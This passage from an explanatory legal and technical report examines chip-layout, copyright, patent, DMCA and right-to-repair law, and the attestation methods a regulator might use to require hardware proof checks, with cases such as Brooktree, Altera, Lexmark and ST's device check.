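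The jury sided with Brooktree, and the Federal Circuit upheld the verdict. The court held that copying a material part of a layout is enough to infringe, and that a jury could reasonably read AMD's paper trail as a record of failures, followed by copying as soon as AMD understood the Brooktree chip correctly. A copier is liable under the Act even if it first tried to do the job without copying.

AMD could have arranged the ten transistors differently. Brooktree's expert showed the jury other layouts of the same circuit, and Plants agreed that the number of possible layouts was conceivably infinite. Brooktree's engineer had changed the arrangement about six times, while Plants never considered an alternative. The law allows the layout of a reverse-engineered chip to resemble the original in substantial part, as long as it is not substantially identical and took real work to design.

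Even a new layout might not have been enough, because Brooktree also had a patent on the memory cell. The jury found that AMD had infringed three Brooktree patents as well as the mask works, and awarded $26 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury Awards $26 Million to San Diego Firm*. The newspaper attributed the award to the patents, but according to the appeal ruling, nobody asked the jury to divide the damages between patents and mask works.

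### Altera v. Clear Logic

Altera sold programmable logic devices, chips that the customer can configure to perform many functions. The customer designed a circuit with Altera's software, which produced a configuration file called a *bitstream*. Customers with large orders sometimes switched later to a fixed chip that performed only the function they had chosen, because it was smaller, used less power and was often cheaper. To switch, they normally had to go back to a high-level description of the circuit and spend several months on a new design that might not work the first time.

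Clear Logic asked Altera's customers for their bitstreams and used a laser process to turn them into fixed chips within a few weeks. The chips were rarely incompatible. Altera was losing millions of dollars in business and sued, claiming that Clear Logic had copied the layouts of three families of chips. A jury agreed, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the result in *Altera Corporation v. Clear Logic, Inc.* (2005).

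Altera claimed that Clear Logic had copied the placement of functional blocks, which are groups of transistors that perform particular logic operations. The claim did not depend on the positions of individual transistors. Clear Logic replied that the arrangement of the blocks was only an idea. The court disagreed, because the blocks are physically present in the chip's layers and their placement affects its performance and timing. A floor plan on paper is a preliminary sketch and gets no protection, but it becomes part of the mask work when it is built into the silicon. The jury then decides whether the similarities are important enough to count as infringement.

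This makes the layout right broader than a ban on tracing a rival's transistors. The added breadth probably matters most for programmable logic, where designers of a compatible chip may have practical reasons to follow the original's block structure. Microcontroller designers have more freedom, because firmware refers to register addresses and doesn't depend on where the timer sits on the silicon.

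The Ninth Circuit also held that a rival may copy a chip's whole layout to reverse engineer it, and that only the rival's new chip has to be original. The trial judge had at one point told the jury that a rival studying a chip could copy only unprotected concepts, but the Ninth Circuit let the verdict stand because other instructions had explained the rule correctly. Judge Rymer agreed with the result but wrote separately to stress that the Act does not protect what a chip does.

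The jury decided only who was liable. By agreement between the companies, the judge set the damages at $30.6 million, plus $5.4 million in interest, and ordered Clear Logic to stop.

Altera also won on claims based on its software license rather than its chip layouts. The license let customers use the software "for the sole purpose of programming logic devices manufactured by ALTERA". Customers broke that term when they gave Clear Logic a bitstream to make a chip, and Altera sued Clear Logic for inducing the breach and interfering with its contracts. Clear Logic argued that the license covered the software but not the files it produced, that federal copyright law overrode the claims, and that Altera was misusing its copyright to control the market for chips. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that copyright law didn't override the claims because they concerned how customers used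 the bitstream, not whether they copied the software. It also held that misuse was a defense only to a copyright claim, which Altera hadn't made.

### What a chip like the GD32F103 may copy

None of these rulings concerns a replacement for the STM32F103. They indicate how a US court would probably reason about such a chip, but they can't establish whether any particular part is lawful.

| Element | Main right | Can a rival copy it? |
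|---|---|---|
| Pinout | None that clearly applies | Almost certainly |
| Register map | Copyright, at most | Probably, where compatibility requires it |
| Layout | Mask work | Only for study, until the right expires |
| Built-in code | Copyright | No, but it can write new code that does the same job |
| Inventions in the circuits | Patents | Not without a license, until the patents expire |
| Processor design | Mainly the designer's copyright and patents | Only under a license, unless the design is open |
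| Brand name and logo | Trademark | No, but it can truthfully claim compatibility |

A pinout lists which function goes on which pin. The 1984 Act protects a chip's mask work, which is the pattern of its layers, so a rival can match the pins without copying the mask work. NEC's V20 and V30, described in Hackaday's *Intel V. NEC* (2023), are an early example. They had the same pins and ran the same instructions as Intel's 8088 and 8086, and the lawsuit that followed was about the code inside the chips. A patent could still cover an unusual way of sending signals over the pins.

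The closest ruling on register maps concerns telephone equipment. Mitel made call controllers, which selected a long-distance carrier and provided features such as speed dialing. Technicians configured them by dialing four-digit codes, much as firmware writes numbers to registers. In the code 0066, for example, 006 selected the serial port's speed setting and the final 6 set it to 4,800 baud. Iqtel made a rival controller that accepted Mitel's codes so that technicians wouldn't have to learn new ones, and Mitel sued for copyright infringement.

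In *Mitel, Inc. v. Iqtel, Inc.* (1997), the Tenth Circuit found that Mitel was unlikely to win. Mitel's own witnesses had testified that they chose the code numbers arbitrarily or in sequence, and the court held that this took too little creativity for copyright. It compared the codes to a manufacturer's part numbers, which another court had refused to protect. Deciding which values to offer for each setting took some creativity, but compatibility, customer demand and technical standards had largely dictated those choices, so copyright didn't protect them either.

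The case supports copying a register map, since most register addresses are similarly arbitrary. However, the court ruled at an early stage, on Mitel's request for a preliminary injunction. The Tenth Circuit also declined to follow another appeals court, which had held that copyright never protects the commands people use to operate a program. A register map with many creative choices that the hardware didn't dictate might therefore get some protection. In 2021 the Supreme Court gave rivals another argument in *Google v. Oracle*. It ruled that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of Java's programming interface was fair use, without deciding whether copyright covered them. Copyright clearly protects manuals and software libraries, so a rival should still write its own.

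The legal question about layout is simpler. ST introduced the STM32F103 in 2007, so any US mask-work right in its first layout expired at the end of 2017, although a later redesign could have its own term. While a layout right lasts, a rival needs its own arrangement of both functional blocks and transistors. Obermaier and colleagues opened the chips and saw different layouts, which is evidence of independent design, but a court would compare the layers in much more detail.

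Copyright in built-in code lasts for decades. In its dispute with Intel over microcode, the low-level program inside a processor, NEC argued that microcode was part of the machine and not a program used in one. NEC already had a patent license from Intel that would have covered hardware, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.* (1989), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected NEC's argument and held that microcode is a computer program that copyright can protect.

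NEC still won, because the judge found that its microcode did not infringe. The evidence included a *clean-room* test, in which an engineer wrote microcode for the same hardware without seeing either company's version. Tech Monitor reported that NEC thought the result closely resembled Intel's code, while Intel saw significant differences. A close resemblance would suggest that the hardware left few ways to write the code. Smarter MSP reports that the court found the test persuasive. The judge also ruled that Intel had forfeited its copyright because licensees had sold many chips without a copyright notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*.

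A rival can therefore write its own bootloader that accepts the same commands as ST's. GigaDevice's chips have their own bootloader. This makes it harder for the two manufacturers whose chips contained near-copies of ST's bootloader to argue that compatibility forced them to copy. But to decide whether they infringed, a court would also need to know, among other things, whether they had permission.

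Patents are the hardest rights to avoid infringing through careful engineering. A patent can cover a circuit or a method even if the rival drew a new layout and wrote new code. Section 906 is no defense because the 1984 Act does not affect patent rights. The rival must find the relevant patents, which usually last 20 years from filing, and either design around them or get a license.

A company that wants to use an Arm processor normally licenses the design from Arm. A license can also save a lot of work. AMD's *Form 10-Q* says that the company's 1982 agreement with Intel helped it acquire products without spending time on reverse engineering. A company that uses RISC-V doesn't need Arm's license but gives up drop-in compatibility.

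Trademark law forbids selling another company's chip under ST's name or logo, as someone did with the relabeled CKS32 chips. A seller may still say truthfully that its chip is compatible with the STM32F103. It is less certain whether a seller may use another company's part number. In 1991 a federal court held that "386" had become a generic name for a kind of processor, so Intel couldn't stop AMD from using it. Another number might still identify one company's products and so be protected.

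### The EU directive and TRIPS

European law takes much the same approach. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive on the legal protection of topographies of semiconductor products* (1986), which took effect in member states' laws in 1987, protects a chip's layout, or "topography", if it results from its creator's own intellectual effort and is not commonplace. Protection generally lasts ten years, but a rival may copy the layout to analyze it and then sell an original one based on what it learned. The directive excludes "encoded information" in the chip, so protection for a bootloader has to come from copyright. IP-PorTal's *Semiconductor Directive* listed the text as in force in April 2026.

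TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets similar minimum rules for all WTO members. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *GATT/Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPs) Agreement, Part II*, members must generally protect chip layouts for at least ten years. They must also ban the unauthorized commercial import or sale of a protected layout, a chip that contains it, or a product that contains such a chip.

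The agreement makes an exception for buyers who had no reason to know that a chip contained a copied layout. After they find out, they may still sell what they have in stock or on order if they pay a reasonable royalty. So even if a chip without a required check also infringed a layout right, an innocent manufacturer could go on selling devices it had already built with the chip.

### Why leaving out a check infringes nothing

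Each of these rights protects something a designer or company created, and a rival infringes it by using that thing without permission. A rival that leaves out a feature uses less of the original. If chip B has its own layout and code, infringes no patents and sells under its own name, chip A's maker has no grounds to sue over the missing verifier.

Patent law makes this especially clear. The jury in *Brooktree* learned that a product infringes a patent claim when it contains each element of the claim. Write $E$ for the set of elements in the claim and $F$ for the features of the product. Setting aside some refinements, the rule is

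$$\text{the product infringes} \iff E \subseteq F$$

Removing a feature from $F$ can end an infringement but ordinarily can't create one. AMD relied on this rule when it argued that its chips always lacked one of the elements in a Brooktree patent. It lost because the jury could reasonably read the patent as covering a circuit whose two modes operated at different times. US courts can also treat a close substitute for a missing element as equivalent to it, but a chip that runs every program contains no substitute for a verifier.

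In *Altera*, Clear Logic left out the main feature of Altera's chips, which was that customers could reprogram them. Altera alleged that Clear Logic had copied its layout and caused customers to break their licenses, but it did not sue over the missing feature.

If chip A's maker discovers that B's maker copied part of A's layout, it could win damages and stop sales of chip B, perhaps for long enough to bankrupt a small company. But B's maker could then sell a chip with a new layout that still had no verifier, so the 1984 Act can't replace a law that requires the check.

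### Using a patent or a key to require the check

The owner of a patent or a secret key can sometimes impose a check by refusing to deal with anyone who leaves it out. Whether this works depends on what the patent or key covers.

A patent on the verifier would not stop chip B, which has no verifier, but it would affect a third company that wanted to build its own verifier and comply with the rule. That company would have to pay for a license or invent another method, while B's maker would pay nothing. A regulator that required a patented check without securing cheap licenses would make compliance more expensive and chip B more attractive.

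A patent can help if it covers something that B needs for its ordinary work. For example, a company might have a patent on the best way to connect thousands of AI chips so that they can train one model. It could license the connection only to manufacturers whose chips check proofs. A manufacturer that used the connection without a license would infringe the patent, and one that took the license but omitted the check would break its terms. The legal offense would be using the connection without permission, and the missing check would only be the owner's reason for refusing permission.

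This would work only while the patent lasted and only in countries where the owner had one. A rival could also design a different connection. It might be slower, but that may not matter to a buyer who wants to avoid the check. An ordinary microcontroller uses no unusual technology, so it would be hard to find a patent that every rival needed.

A secret key can have a similar effect without a patent. The film industry scrambled its DVDs, and an industry body gave the unscrambling keys only to manufacturers that accepted its rules on copying. Someone could lawfully build a player that ignored the rules, but without a key it couldn't play most commercial films.

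To enforce proof checks this way, a software company would encrypt its programs and supply the key $k$ only to manufacturers whose chips had a verifier. Chip B could run the program $p$, but it would receive only the encrypted version $\mathrm{Enc}_k(p)$, which it couldn't use without the key. This would give manufacturers a commercial reason to include the verifier, and it might work well for an AI company that kept its models secret and wanted to control where they ran.

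But B would still run every program that its owner could get unencrypted, including open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, and models the owner had trained. Keys can also leak. In 1999 programmers found a key left unprotected in one software DVD player, and soon anyone could download a program that unscrambled the discs. Extracting a key from a certified chip would be circumvention, which other laws address. Companies have also tried to stop rivals by designing their own products to reject chips without the right code, as Lexmark did with printer cartridges.

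Altera's license suggests a third method. A company whose programming tools most developers use could license them only for chips that have a verifier. A chip maker that encouraged its customers to break this condition could be liable even if it had never signed the license, as Clear Logic was. But Clear Logic's business depended entirely on files from Altera's software. If B's maker wrote its own tools or its customers used open-source ones, the license would not apply.

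All three methods also depend on the owner wanting to insist on the check. Altera enforced its license because Clear Logic was taking its business. A patent owner that mainly wants royalties might earn more by licensing chip B as well, which patent law would allow. A regulator could acquire the patent or control the keys itself, but this would help only if B's maker or customers needed something the regulator could withhold.

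## Private checks that reject compatible chips: STMicroelectronics and Lexmark

A company that sells several products that work together can make one of them reject a rival's chip. ST does this with its programming tools, and Lexmark, an American printer company, did it with its printers. No law required this, and both companies were protecting their sales. But a regulator that wanted machines to reject chips that don't check proofs would have to use similar methods.

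### ST's license and device check

Many STM32 developers use free software from ST, including libraries of ready-made code and STM32CubeIDE, a program for writing and debugging firmware and loading it into a chip. Under the October 2025 revision of STMicroelectronics' *Ultimate Liberty Software License Agreement*, people may run the software "solely and exclusively" on processors made by or for ST. The same limit applies to modified versions, and anyone who breaks it loses the right to use the software.

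Some of ST's code has looser terms. Bosch Sensortec, a sensor company, lists ST's driver library for the STM32F4 under the BSD license, which lets people run the code on any hardware. It lists ST's USB library under the restrictive license. Under these licenses, a developer could adapt the drivers to a rival's chip but would need USB code from elsewhere.

ST's staff interpret the restriction as covering compatible chips. In *Will using APM 32 MCUs produced and sold by GEELY company instead*, ACALI.1 (2022) wrote on ST's support forum that code compiled for an ST chip also worked on an APM32, and asked whether this broke any license. An ST moderator replied that ST had not licensed any of the clones and that running its firmware libraries on them violated the terms. The moderator also called it "mean and disrespectful" to use ST's free software on cheap clones. Two years later, another user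 pointed out that Segger, which makes debugging tools, had announced a partnership with the APM32's maker. The moderator answered that only ST could give permission to use ST's software.

As with Altera's license, it is the customer who breaks the terms, in this case the developer who runs ST's code on a chip the license doesn't allow. The chip's maker is at risk mainly if it encourages the breach.

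ST also enforces the restriction with a technical check. Fixer (2019), in *Error in initializing ST-LINK device. Reason*, described trying to use STM32CubeIDE with Blue Pills, which are cheap hobby boards designed around the STM32F103. The software stopped with the message "Could not verify ST device". The error went away after Fixer replaced the chips with new ones from DigiKey, a large distributor.

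The check also rejects correctly labeled chips. In *CuteMXIDE does not work with GD32-H405 boards*, sailorXY (2023) had bought a board that Olimex openly sold with a GigaDevice chip, because the ST version was out of stock, and got the same error. According to the session log, the debugger connected to the chip, then the development environment read a short block of data from it and closed the connection. Olimex's support manager replied that ST would never support GigaDevice's chips in its own software, and suggested a commercial environment from IAR or OpenOCD, an open-source debugging tool.

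### What the check blocks

ST's check blocks less than the error message suggests. Fixer could still load firmware with an older ST tool, and another user in the thread reported in 2021 that ST's newer programming tool didn't check for clones either. In March 2026, sonleduc reported in *Failed to start GDB server when debugging STM32F103C8T6* that the newer tool could load firmware but STM32CubeIDE couldn't debug it. The error message was different, but other users thought the likely cause was a counterfeit chip or programmer. These reports suggest that ST mainly blocks debugging in its own environment.

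The check does not affect other companies' tools, GigaDevice's own code libraries, or finished products. STM32CubeIDE looks for an ST chip when a developer connects a chip to a computer, but a washing machine with a GD32 inside never connects to STM32CubeIDE. Once the factory has loaded the firmware, nothing in the machine has to check who made the chip.

ST has some influence over independent toolmakers. In *Config for GD32 MCUs*, Kanifol (2021) asked Sysprogs to support GigaDevice's chips in its VisualGDB development tool. Sysprogs refused, citing ST's license, the larger choice of ST libraries and examples, and the low number of web searches for compatible chips. It also said it was an official ST partner and thought it fair to recommend genuine ST parts, since their sales pay for ST's free software.

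Customers objected that GigaDevice had a license from Arm, that DigiKey and other major distributors sold its chips, and that it supplied its own drivers. One had just paid $125 each for a hundred ST chips that used to cost $7, and had spent over $10,000 redesigning boards for a GigaDevice part. In August 2022 Sysprogs said it would add support if enough paying users wanted it or if someone covered the cost. ST's partners can therefore make a rival's chip less convenient, but only while they expect to gain more from cooperating with ST than from serving the rival's customers.

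In April 2025 an ST moderator closed Fixer's thread, saying that Blue Pills contain an "illegally cloned" STM32F103. This is fair for a chip with ST's name falsely printed on it, though "counterfeit" would be more precise. It is misleading for the GD32F103, which GigaDevice designed itself and sells under its own trademark. The moderator did not name a right that the cloned chips infringed. The software check cannot identify which chips are illegal, because it gives the same message for a relabeled chip and an openly sold GD32. It is designed to detect whether ST made the chip, so a regulator could not use it to learn whether the chip checks proofs.

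### Lexmark's printer and the chip that answered it

Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount to business customers who agreed to use each cartridge once and return it to Lexmark. It also sold full-price cartridges that anyone could refill. To stop other companies from refilling the discounted ones, Lexmark put a chip on each cartridge.

The Sixth Circuit's *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2004), a federal appeals ruling, describes how the check worked. Whenever someone turned on the printer or opened and shut its door, the printer and the cartridge chip each used SHA-1, a publicly available algorithm, to calculate a code from data in the chip's memory. The printer worked normally if the codes matched; otherwise, it displayed an error message and would not print.

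Static Control Components of North Carolina sold cartridge refillers a replacement chip called SMARTEK, which gave the printer a code the printer accepted. The company advertised that finding the code by trying every eight-byte combination would take years on the fastest computer available. There are $2^{64}$ combinations, or about 18 billion billion, so a search at a billion tries per second could take 585 years.

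The printer's second test used a program on Lexmark's cartridge chip. The program was at most 55 bytes long and estimated how much toner was left. The printer copied it, did a calculation on all its bytes and compared the result with a number stored elsewhere on the chip. Static Control copied the program exactly so that SMARTEK would pass.

Lexmark sued Static Control at the end of 2002, claiming that it had infringed Lexmark's copyright in the toner program and violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that bans selling devices designed to circumvent controls on access to copyrighted works. The trial judge thought Lexmark was likely to win and ordered Static Control to stop selling the chips while the case continued. In October 2004 the Sixth Circuit set the order aside.

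The trial judge had reasoned that copyright protected the toner program because programmers could have written it in many ways. Lexmark's expert said there were more than 50. The Sixth Circuit held that the alternatives had to be practical. The printer understood only eight commands and downloaded only 55 bytes, which left little room for creativity. More importantly, if Static Control changed a single byte of the program, the printer would stop working unless Static Control also changed the stored number to match. Static Control's expert testified that finding the new number without Lexmark's help was "computationally impossible", and Lexmark did not dispute this.

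The toner program therefore worked as a password. Copyright generally doesn't protect a sequence that a rival must reproduce exactly to make a compatible product. Lexmark pointed out that it had creatively inserted its stock symbol, "LXK", into the program, but the printer included those bytes in its calculation too, so they were part of the password.

However, a rival is not free to copy everything connected with a lock. The Federal Circuit had held that copyright protected the program in Nintendo's game cartridges that generated a signal to unlock the console. The Sixth Circuit explained that many different programs could have generated that signal, so a rival could have written its own. Lexmark's printer, by contrast, examined the bytes of the program itself.

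Lexmark's DMCA claims also failed. Lexmark argued that the exchange of codes controlled access to the larger program that ran the printer, but anyone who bought a printer could read that program straight from its memory because Lexmark had not encrypted it. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. SMARTEK replaced the chip that contained Lexmark's toner program, so it didn't give anyone access to that program. The court also thought Static Control could probably rely on a DMCA exception for making independently written programs work together.

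The three judges disagreed about how broad the ruling should be. Judge Merritt wanted to make clear that a company couldn't win a future case just by writing a more creative toner program or blocking other ways of reading the printer's code. He would have required proof that the rival meant to pirate a copyrighted work. Judge Feikens thought the toner program might deserve copyright and that competitors might be able to make working cartridges without copying it, so he would have sent that question back for more evidence. But all three agreed that Congress had not intended the DMCA to give companies a monopoly on parts for products people had already bought.

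The dispute continued after the 2004 ruling. Static Control redesigned its chips and asked a court to declare that they infringed no copyright, and Lexmark responded with copyright and patent claims. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Static Control v. Lexmark Int'l* (2012), the copyright claims never reached the jury, which considered whether Static Control had induced others to infringe Lexmark's patents. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in a separate case that Lexmark could not use its patents to enforce the single-use condition on cartridges it had already sold.

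### Why chip B is a harder target than SMARTEK

Lexmark's printer required the cartridge chip to pass a check, just as chip A in the proof-check proposal requires the program to pass one. Chip B therefore resembles a rival company's printer that accepts any cartridge. Lexmark could hardly have sued that printer's maker for getting around a check the printer never had.

Static Control's chip had to give a response that Lexmark's printer would accept. Lexmark could sue over that response, though it failed to keep its injunction. B's maker includes no such response, because no other machine requires one from B. B therefore circumvents nothing, and the Sixth Circuit observed that a circumvention device "must indeed circumvent something".

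The DMCA is also meant to protect copyrighted works, while a proof check is meant to protect the public from dangerous programs. B's maker would be in Static Control's position only if another machine required B to supply something that only a certified chip can provide.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation by a chip does this with digital signatures. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. **Secret key.** While the factory is making chip A, the chip generates a secret key $s$ and a matching public key $q$. The secret key stays inside the chip. Anyone who has $q$ can check a signature made with $s$ but can't make one.
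2. **Certificate.** The chip's maker signs a statement that $q$ belongs to a chip of type A. Other machines know the maker's public key $m$, so they can check this signature.
3. **Challenge.** Before a server supplies something valuable, it sends the chip a new random number $r$.
4. **Signed reply.** The chip calculates a fingerprint $h$ of the program it is running. It signs $r$ and $h$ together with its secret key and returns the signature $\sigma$, the fingerprint and the certificate.
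5. **Decision.** The server checks both signatures and looks up the chip type and the program on its lists of what it accepts. It then serves the chip or refuses.

If $L$ is the list of approved chip types and $P$ the list of acceptable program fingerprints, the server's rule is

$$\text{serve} \iff \mathrm{valid}_m(\text{certificate}) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{valid}_q(\sigma, r, h) \,\wedge\, \text{type} \in L \,\wedge\, h \in P$$

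A server that relies on chip A to reject unproved programs could leave out the last condition and accept any program that A will run.

The random challenge prevents an attacker from reusing a recorded reply. If the challenge is 128 bits long and an attacker has recorded replies to a million challenges, the chance that the next challenge is one of them is about 3 in $10^{33}$. Signatures also improve on Lexmark's method, in which both the printer and the cartridge had to be able to calculate the code. A server that checks signatures needs only public keys, so breaking into it doesn't reveal how to imitate a chip.

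Suppose a company uses this method before it sends out an encrypted AI model. Chip A signs the challenge and presents its certificate, and the company's server sends it the model and the decryption key. Chip B may have a valid certificate from its own maker that identifies it as type B, but the server refuses it because type B isn't on its list. B can't pass as type A because it has no secret key that A's maker has certified.

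B's maker could overcome this only by obtaining one of A's keys and passing B off as A. That changes its legal position, because selling a chip that falsely identifies itself as a certified one might break fraud laws, and might also violate the DMCA if the attestation protects an encrypted copyrighted work. The Sixth Circuit contrasted Lexmark's unencrypted printer program with encrypted films on DVD.

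### What a signed reply cannot prove

A valid reply proves that someone with a key certified for chip A signed the new challenge. To conclude that chip A is running an approved program, the server must also assume that the key has never left the chip, that the chip reports its program accurately, and that the chip's maker certified the key correctly.

A secret key stored in a microcontroller may not stay secret. Obermaier and colleagues extracted the firmware from all six microcontrollers they tested, and they would also have obtained any key stored with it. Many companies therefore put the key in a separate security chip with stronger protection.

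Even these keys can get out. *Accessory Authentication* (2024), by the security company IOActive, compares the security chip in a genuine accessory with the one in an unlicensed clone. The two chips had the same eight-pin footprint and similar markings, but when the researchers opened the packages, they found different silicon. The clone's die was about 40% as large as the original's by area. Since the clone's maker had not reused a genuine chip, the researchers concluded that it must have obtained the authentication key somehow and put it in its own chip. A company that does this can make as many clones as it likes.

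Unlike the original, the clone had a fine mesh of wires covering its die to detect tampering. The researchers thought the clone's maker most likely added the mesh to stop other companies from copying the key in turn. They also suggested that a separate company might have broken the system and sold the clone as a drop-in replacement, which would explain why it fitted the same place on the board. A security chip can therefore have a pin-compatible replacement too, but this one works only because it contains another company's secret key.

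Giving every chip its own key limits the damage from a copied key. If the same key turns up in thousands of devices, a server can stop accepting it without affecting other customers. But this works only if the devices regularly contact a server that keeps track of the keys. An accessory that proves its identity to a device with no network connection could keep using a copied key for years.

A genuine key also can't show that the verifier works. Chip A would still send valid replies if a programming mistake made it accept every proof, as the duplicated line in Apple's code made browsers accept bad signatures. The certificate records the maker's or regulator's belief that chips of type A check proofs, and that belief may be wrong.

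The reply also doesn't show which chip does the rest of the work. The owner of a machine with both chips could let A answer the challenge and use B for everything else. The server can make this harder by encrypting what it sends so that only the chip that signed the reply can read it. A must then not release the decrypted material, or the owner could pass it on to B. A's replies also can't reveal what the owner does with other machines that never contact the server.

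### Where B needs something from another machine

Attestation restricts B only if B's owner needs something from a machine that requires a valid reply. Lexmark's position was strong because a toner cartridge is useless without a printer, and its customers had already bought the printer. ST's is weaker because developers can get tools from IAR or the OpenOCD project, which don't require an ST chip.

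When several suppliers offer the same thing, a check works only if all of them require it. If ten companies sell access to a similar AI model and nine require attestation from chip A, the owner of chip B can go to the tenth, which stands to earn more as the others turn more customers away. The nine may then question a check that loses them business and that their customers never asked for. A law that required all ten to check would solve this problem within its territory.

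Many chips can work without outside approval or support once they leave the factory. A washing machine's microcontroller can run the same firmware for 15 years without contacting another computer. A drone's microcontroller can run open-source flight software without outside authorization, unless the drone has to authenticate itself to a network before it may fly. Large AI data centers depend much more on other companies' software and networks, and a later section considers attestation there.

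### The EU's right-to-repair directive

Some recent laws limit when manufacturers can reject compatible parts. These laws are mainly meant to make repairs cheaper and reduce waste, but they could also affect a rule requiring devices to reject chips that don't check proofs.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1799* (2024) requires manufacturers to repair certain products. Article 5(6) of the text published by the Council of the European Union also forbids them to use contracts, hardware or software to impede repair unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify it. In particular, they may not stop independent repairers from using compatible or second-hand parts that comply with EU and national law, including the rules on product safety and intellectual property.

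The article gives only one example of a legitimate factor, the protection of intellectual property, and doesn't mention cybersecurity. A manufacturer could argue that preventing break-ins is also a legitimate and objective reason to reject a part, and courts may have to decide how strong the evidence must be.

A proof check required by law would be easier to defend than a voluntary one, because the directive protects compatible parts only if they conform to legal requirements. If EU law required a particular microcontroller to check proofs, a replacement without the check would not conform, and the manufacturer could probably make its device reject the part. A manufacturer that added the check voluntarily would need its own justification for rejecting the part.

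These rules cover only goods that consumers buy and that appear in an annex, which includes washing machines, dishwashers, refrigerators, vacuum cleaners, phones and tablets. The annex also includes servers and data storage products, but a company that buys servers for a data center is not a consumer. Printers are not in the annex. According to the European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods*, member states had to apply the rules from July 31, 2026, and domestic space heaters joined the annex on the same day.

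### Oregon's limit on parts pairing

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) is more specific, defining *parts pairing* as a manufacturer's practice of using software to identify components through a unique identifier. For example, a phone that checks its screen's serial number can reject a replacement screen even if it works.

The law bars manufacturers from using parts pairing to prevent an owner or independent repairer from installing or using an "otherwise functional" part, including one the manufacturer hasn't approved. It also bars them from using pairing to reduce a device's performance or to display misleading warnings that the owner can't immediately dismiss. Apple, which uses parts pairing in iPhones, opposed this part of the bill, as VanderHart (2024) reported for Oregon Public Broadcasting. It had supported a California repair law that didn't address the practice.

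Oregon's exceptions for safety and security are narrow. Manufacturers may still use pairing to reduce the functionality of a battery that overheats. They also don't have to supply special tools that would disable an owner's anti-theft or privacy settings without the owner's permission. The law excludes categories of products, including medical devices, motor vehicles, video game consoles and electric toothbrushes. But it has no general exception for manufacturers that reject parts for security reasons.

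The words "otherwise functional" could therefore matter a great deal for chip B. An owner would say that B functions because it does all of A's ordinary work. The manufacturer would reply that a chip without a required safety check is not fully functional. The law doesn't settle this, and a legislature that wanted devices to reject B should say so.

Attestation fits Oregon's definition of parts pairing quite well if each chip has its own key, since the key is a unique identifier. ST's device check fits less clearly, because a code that identifies only the manufacturer is the same in millions of chips. The ban applies to the device's manufacturer, so it may also not cover another company's server. An AI company might therefore be allowed to refuse to send its model to a phone with the wrong chip, even if the phone's manufacturer could not lawfully make the phone reject that chip.

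The ban applies to consumer devices first made and sold after January 1, 2025. Under Oregon Statutes' *§ 646A.856* (2026), the duty to provide manuals, tools and parts goes back further, to phones dating from July 2021 and other equipment dating from July 2015. As of December 2026, manufacturers must already obey the ban, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1,000 for each day of a violation, only for violations on or after July 1, 2027.

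Protection for compatible parts is spreading. A 2025 Oregon law gave owners of powered wheelchairs a right to parts and repair information from January 2026, according to the *Oregon Right to Repair Summary*. Colorado's ban on parts pairing, which covers most digital electronics, took effect the same month, according to Compliance & Risks' *State by State Comparison Right to Repair Legislation Across the US* (2026).

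A legislature could still require a proof check without giving the original manufacturer control over repairs. A public body could test chips from any company and sign certificates for those with a working verifier. A device would then accept a GigaDevice replacement that had a verifier and reject an ST chip that lacked one. Oregon would need to make an exception to its ban on parts pairing, at least for devices that reject a chip based on its individual key.

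## US laws that made recorders obey a copy-control signal

ST and Lexmark chose to build checks into their own products, but a legislature can ban the sale of any device that lacks one. The United States tried this three times between 1992 and 2003, each time to limit the copying of music, films or television.

In all three cases, copyright owners or broadcasters could send a signal along with the music or picture, and the device was supposed to respond by limiting copies. A recorder that ignored the signal could still make a good copy, just as chip B can run a program without looking for a proof.

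### Copy bits and the Audio Home Recording Act

Each time a cassette is copied, the new copy has more hiss and sounds worse. With the digital recorders that reached consumers in the 1980s, a copy of a copy sounded almost the same as the original. Record companies feared that a long chain of people would copy from one another, starting with a single purchased disc. In 1990, songwriters sued Sony over its digital tape recorders.

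The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, as published in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, requires every digital audio recorder to contain the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) or something equivalent. Companies that make or import the recorders must also pay copyright owners and performers 2% of the price of each one, usually between $1 and $8, and 3% of the price of blank media. In return, nobody can sue for copyright infringement over the sale of these recorders or over consumers' noncommercial copying of music with them.

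SCMS relies on a few bits of data that travel with the music. They record whether anyone claims copyright in it and whether the source is an original or a copy. The recorder reads these bits, decides whether to record and writes new bits on the copy:

| Code on the source | Does it record? | Code on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright claimed, original | Yes | Copyright claimed, copy |
| Copyright claimed, copy | No | None, since there is no copy |
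| Copyright not claimed | Yes | Copyright not claimed |
| No code | Yes | Copyright claimed, original |

People can therefore make as many copies as they like from a purchased disc, but they can't copy the copies. Without SCMS, if everyone who gets a recording makes five copies for other people, the sixth round alone produces $5^6 = 15{,}625$ copies. SCMS would limit the total to the five copies made in the first round.

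Section 1002(a) of the Act bans the import, manufacture or distribution of a digital audio recorder that doesn't conform to SCMS or an approved alternative. Section 1002(c) bans devices and services whose primary purpose or effect is to bypass the system. A court can award up to $2,500 per device for violating either provision. A company that sells a nonconforming recorder is therefore liable even if it did nothing to bypass the system on other devices.

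Section 1002(a) also lets a company design its own system if it has the same functional characteristics as SCMS and exchanges the codes accurately with SCMS devices. A similar law for proof checks would cover chip B without giving chip A's maker a monopoly, but only if B met the law's definition of a covered product. That definition turned out to be the weak point of the SCMS law.

### Why the Rio was not a recorder

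In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music, copied as MP3 files from a computer. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major record companies, asked a court to stop Diamond from selling the Rio because the player had no SCMS and Diamond had paid no royalties. The trial judge refused, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in June 1999.

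Judge O’Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, worked through three definitions, each of which depends on the next:

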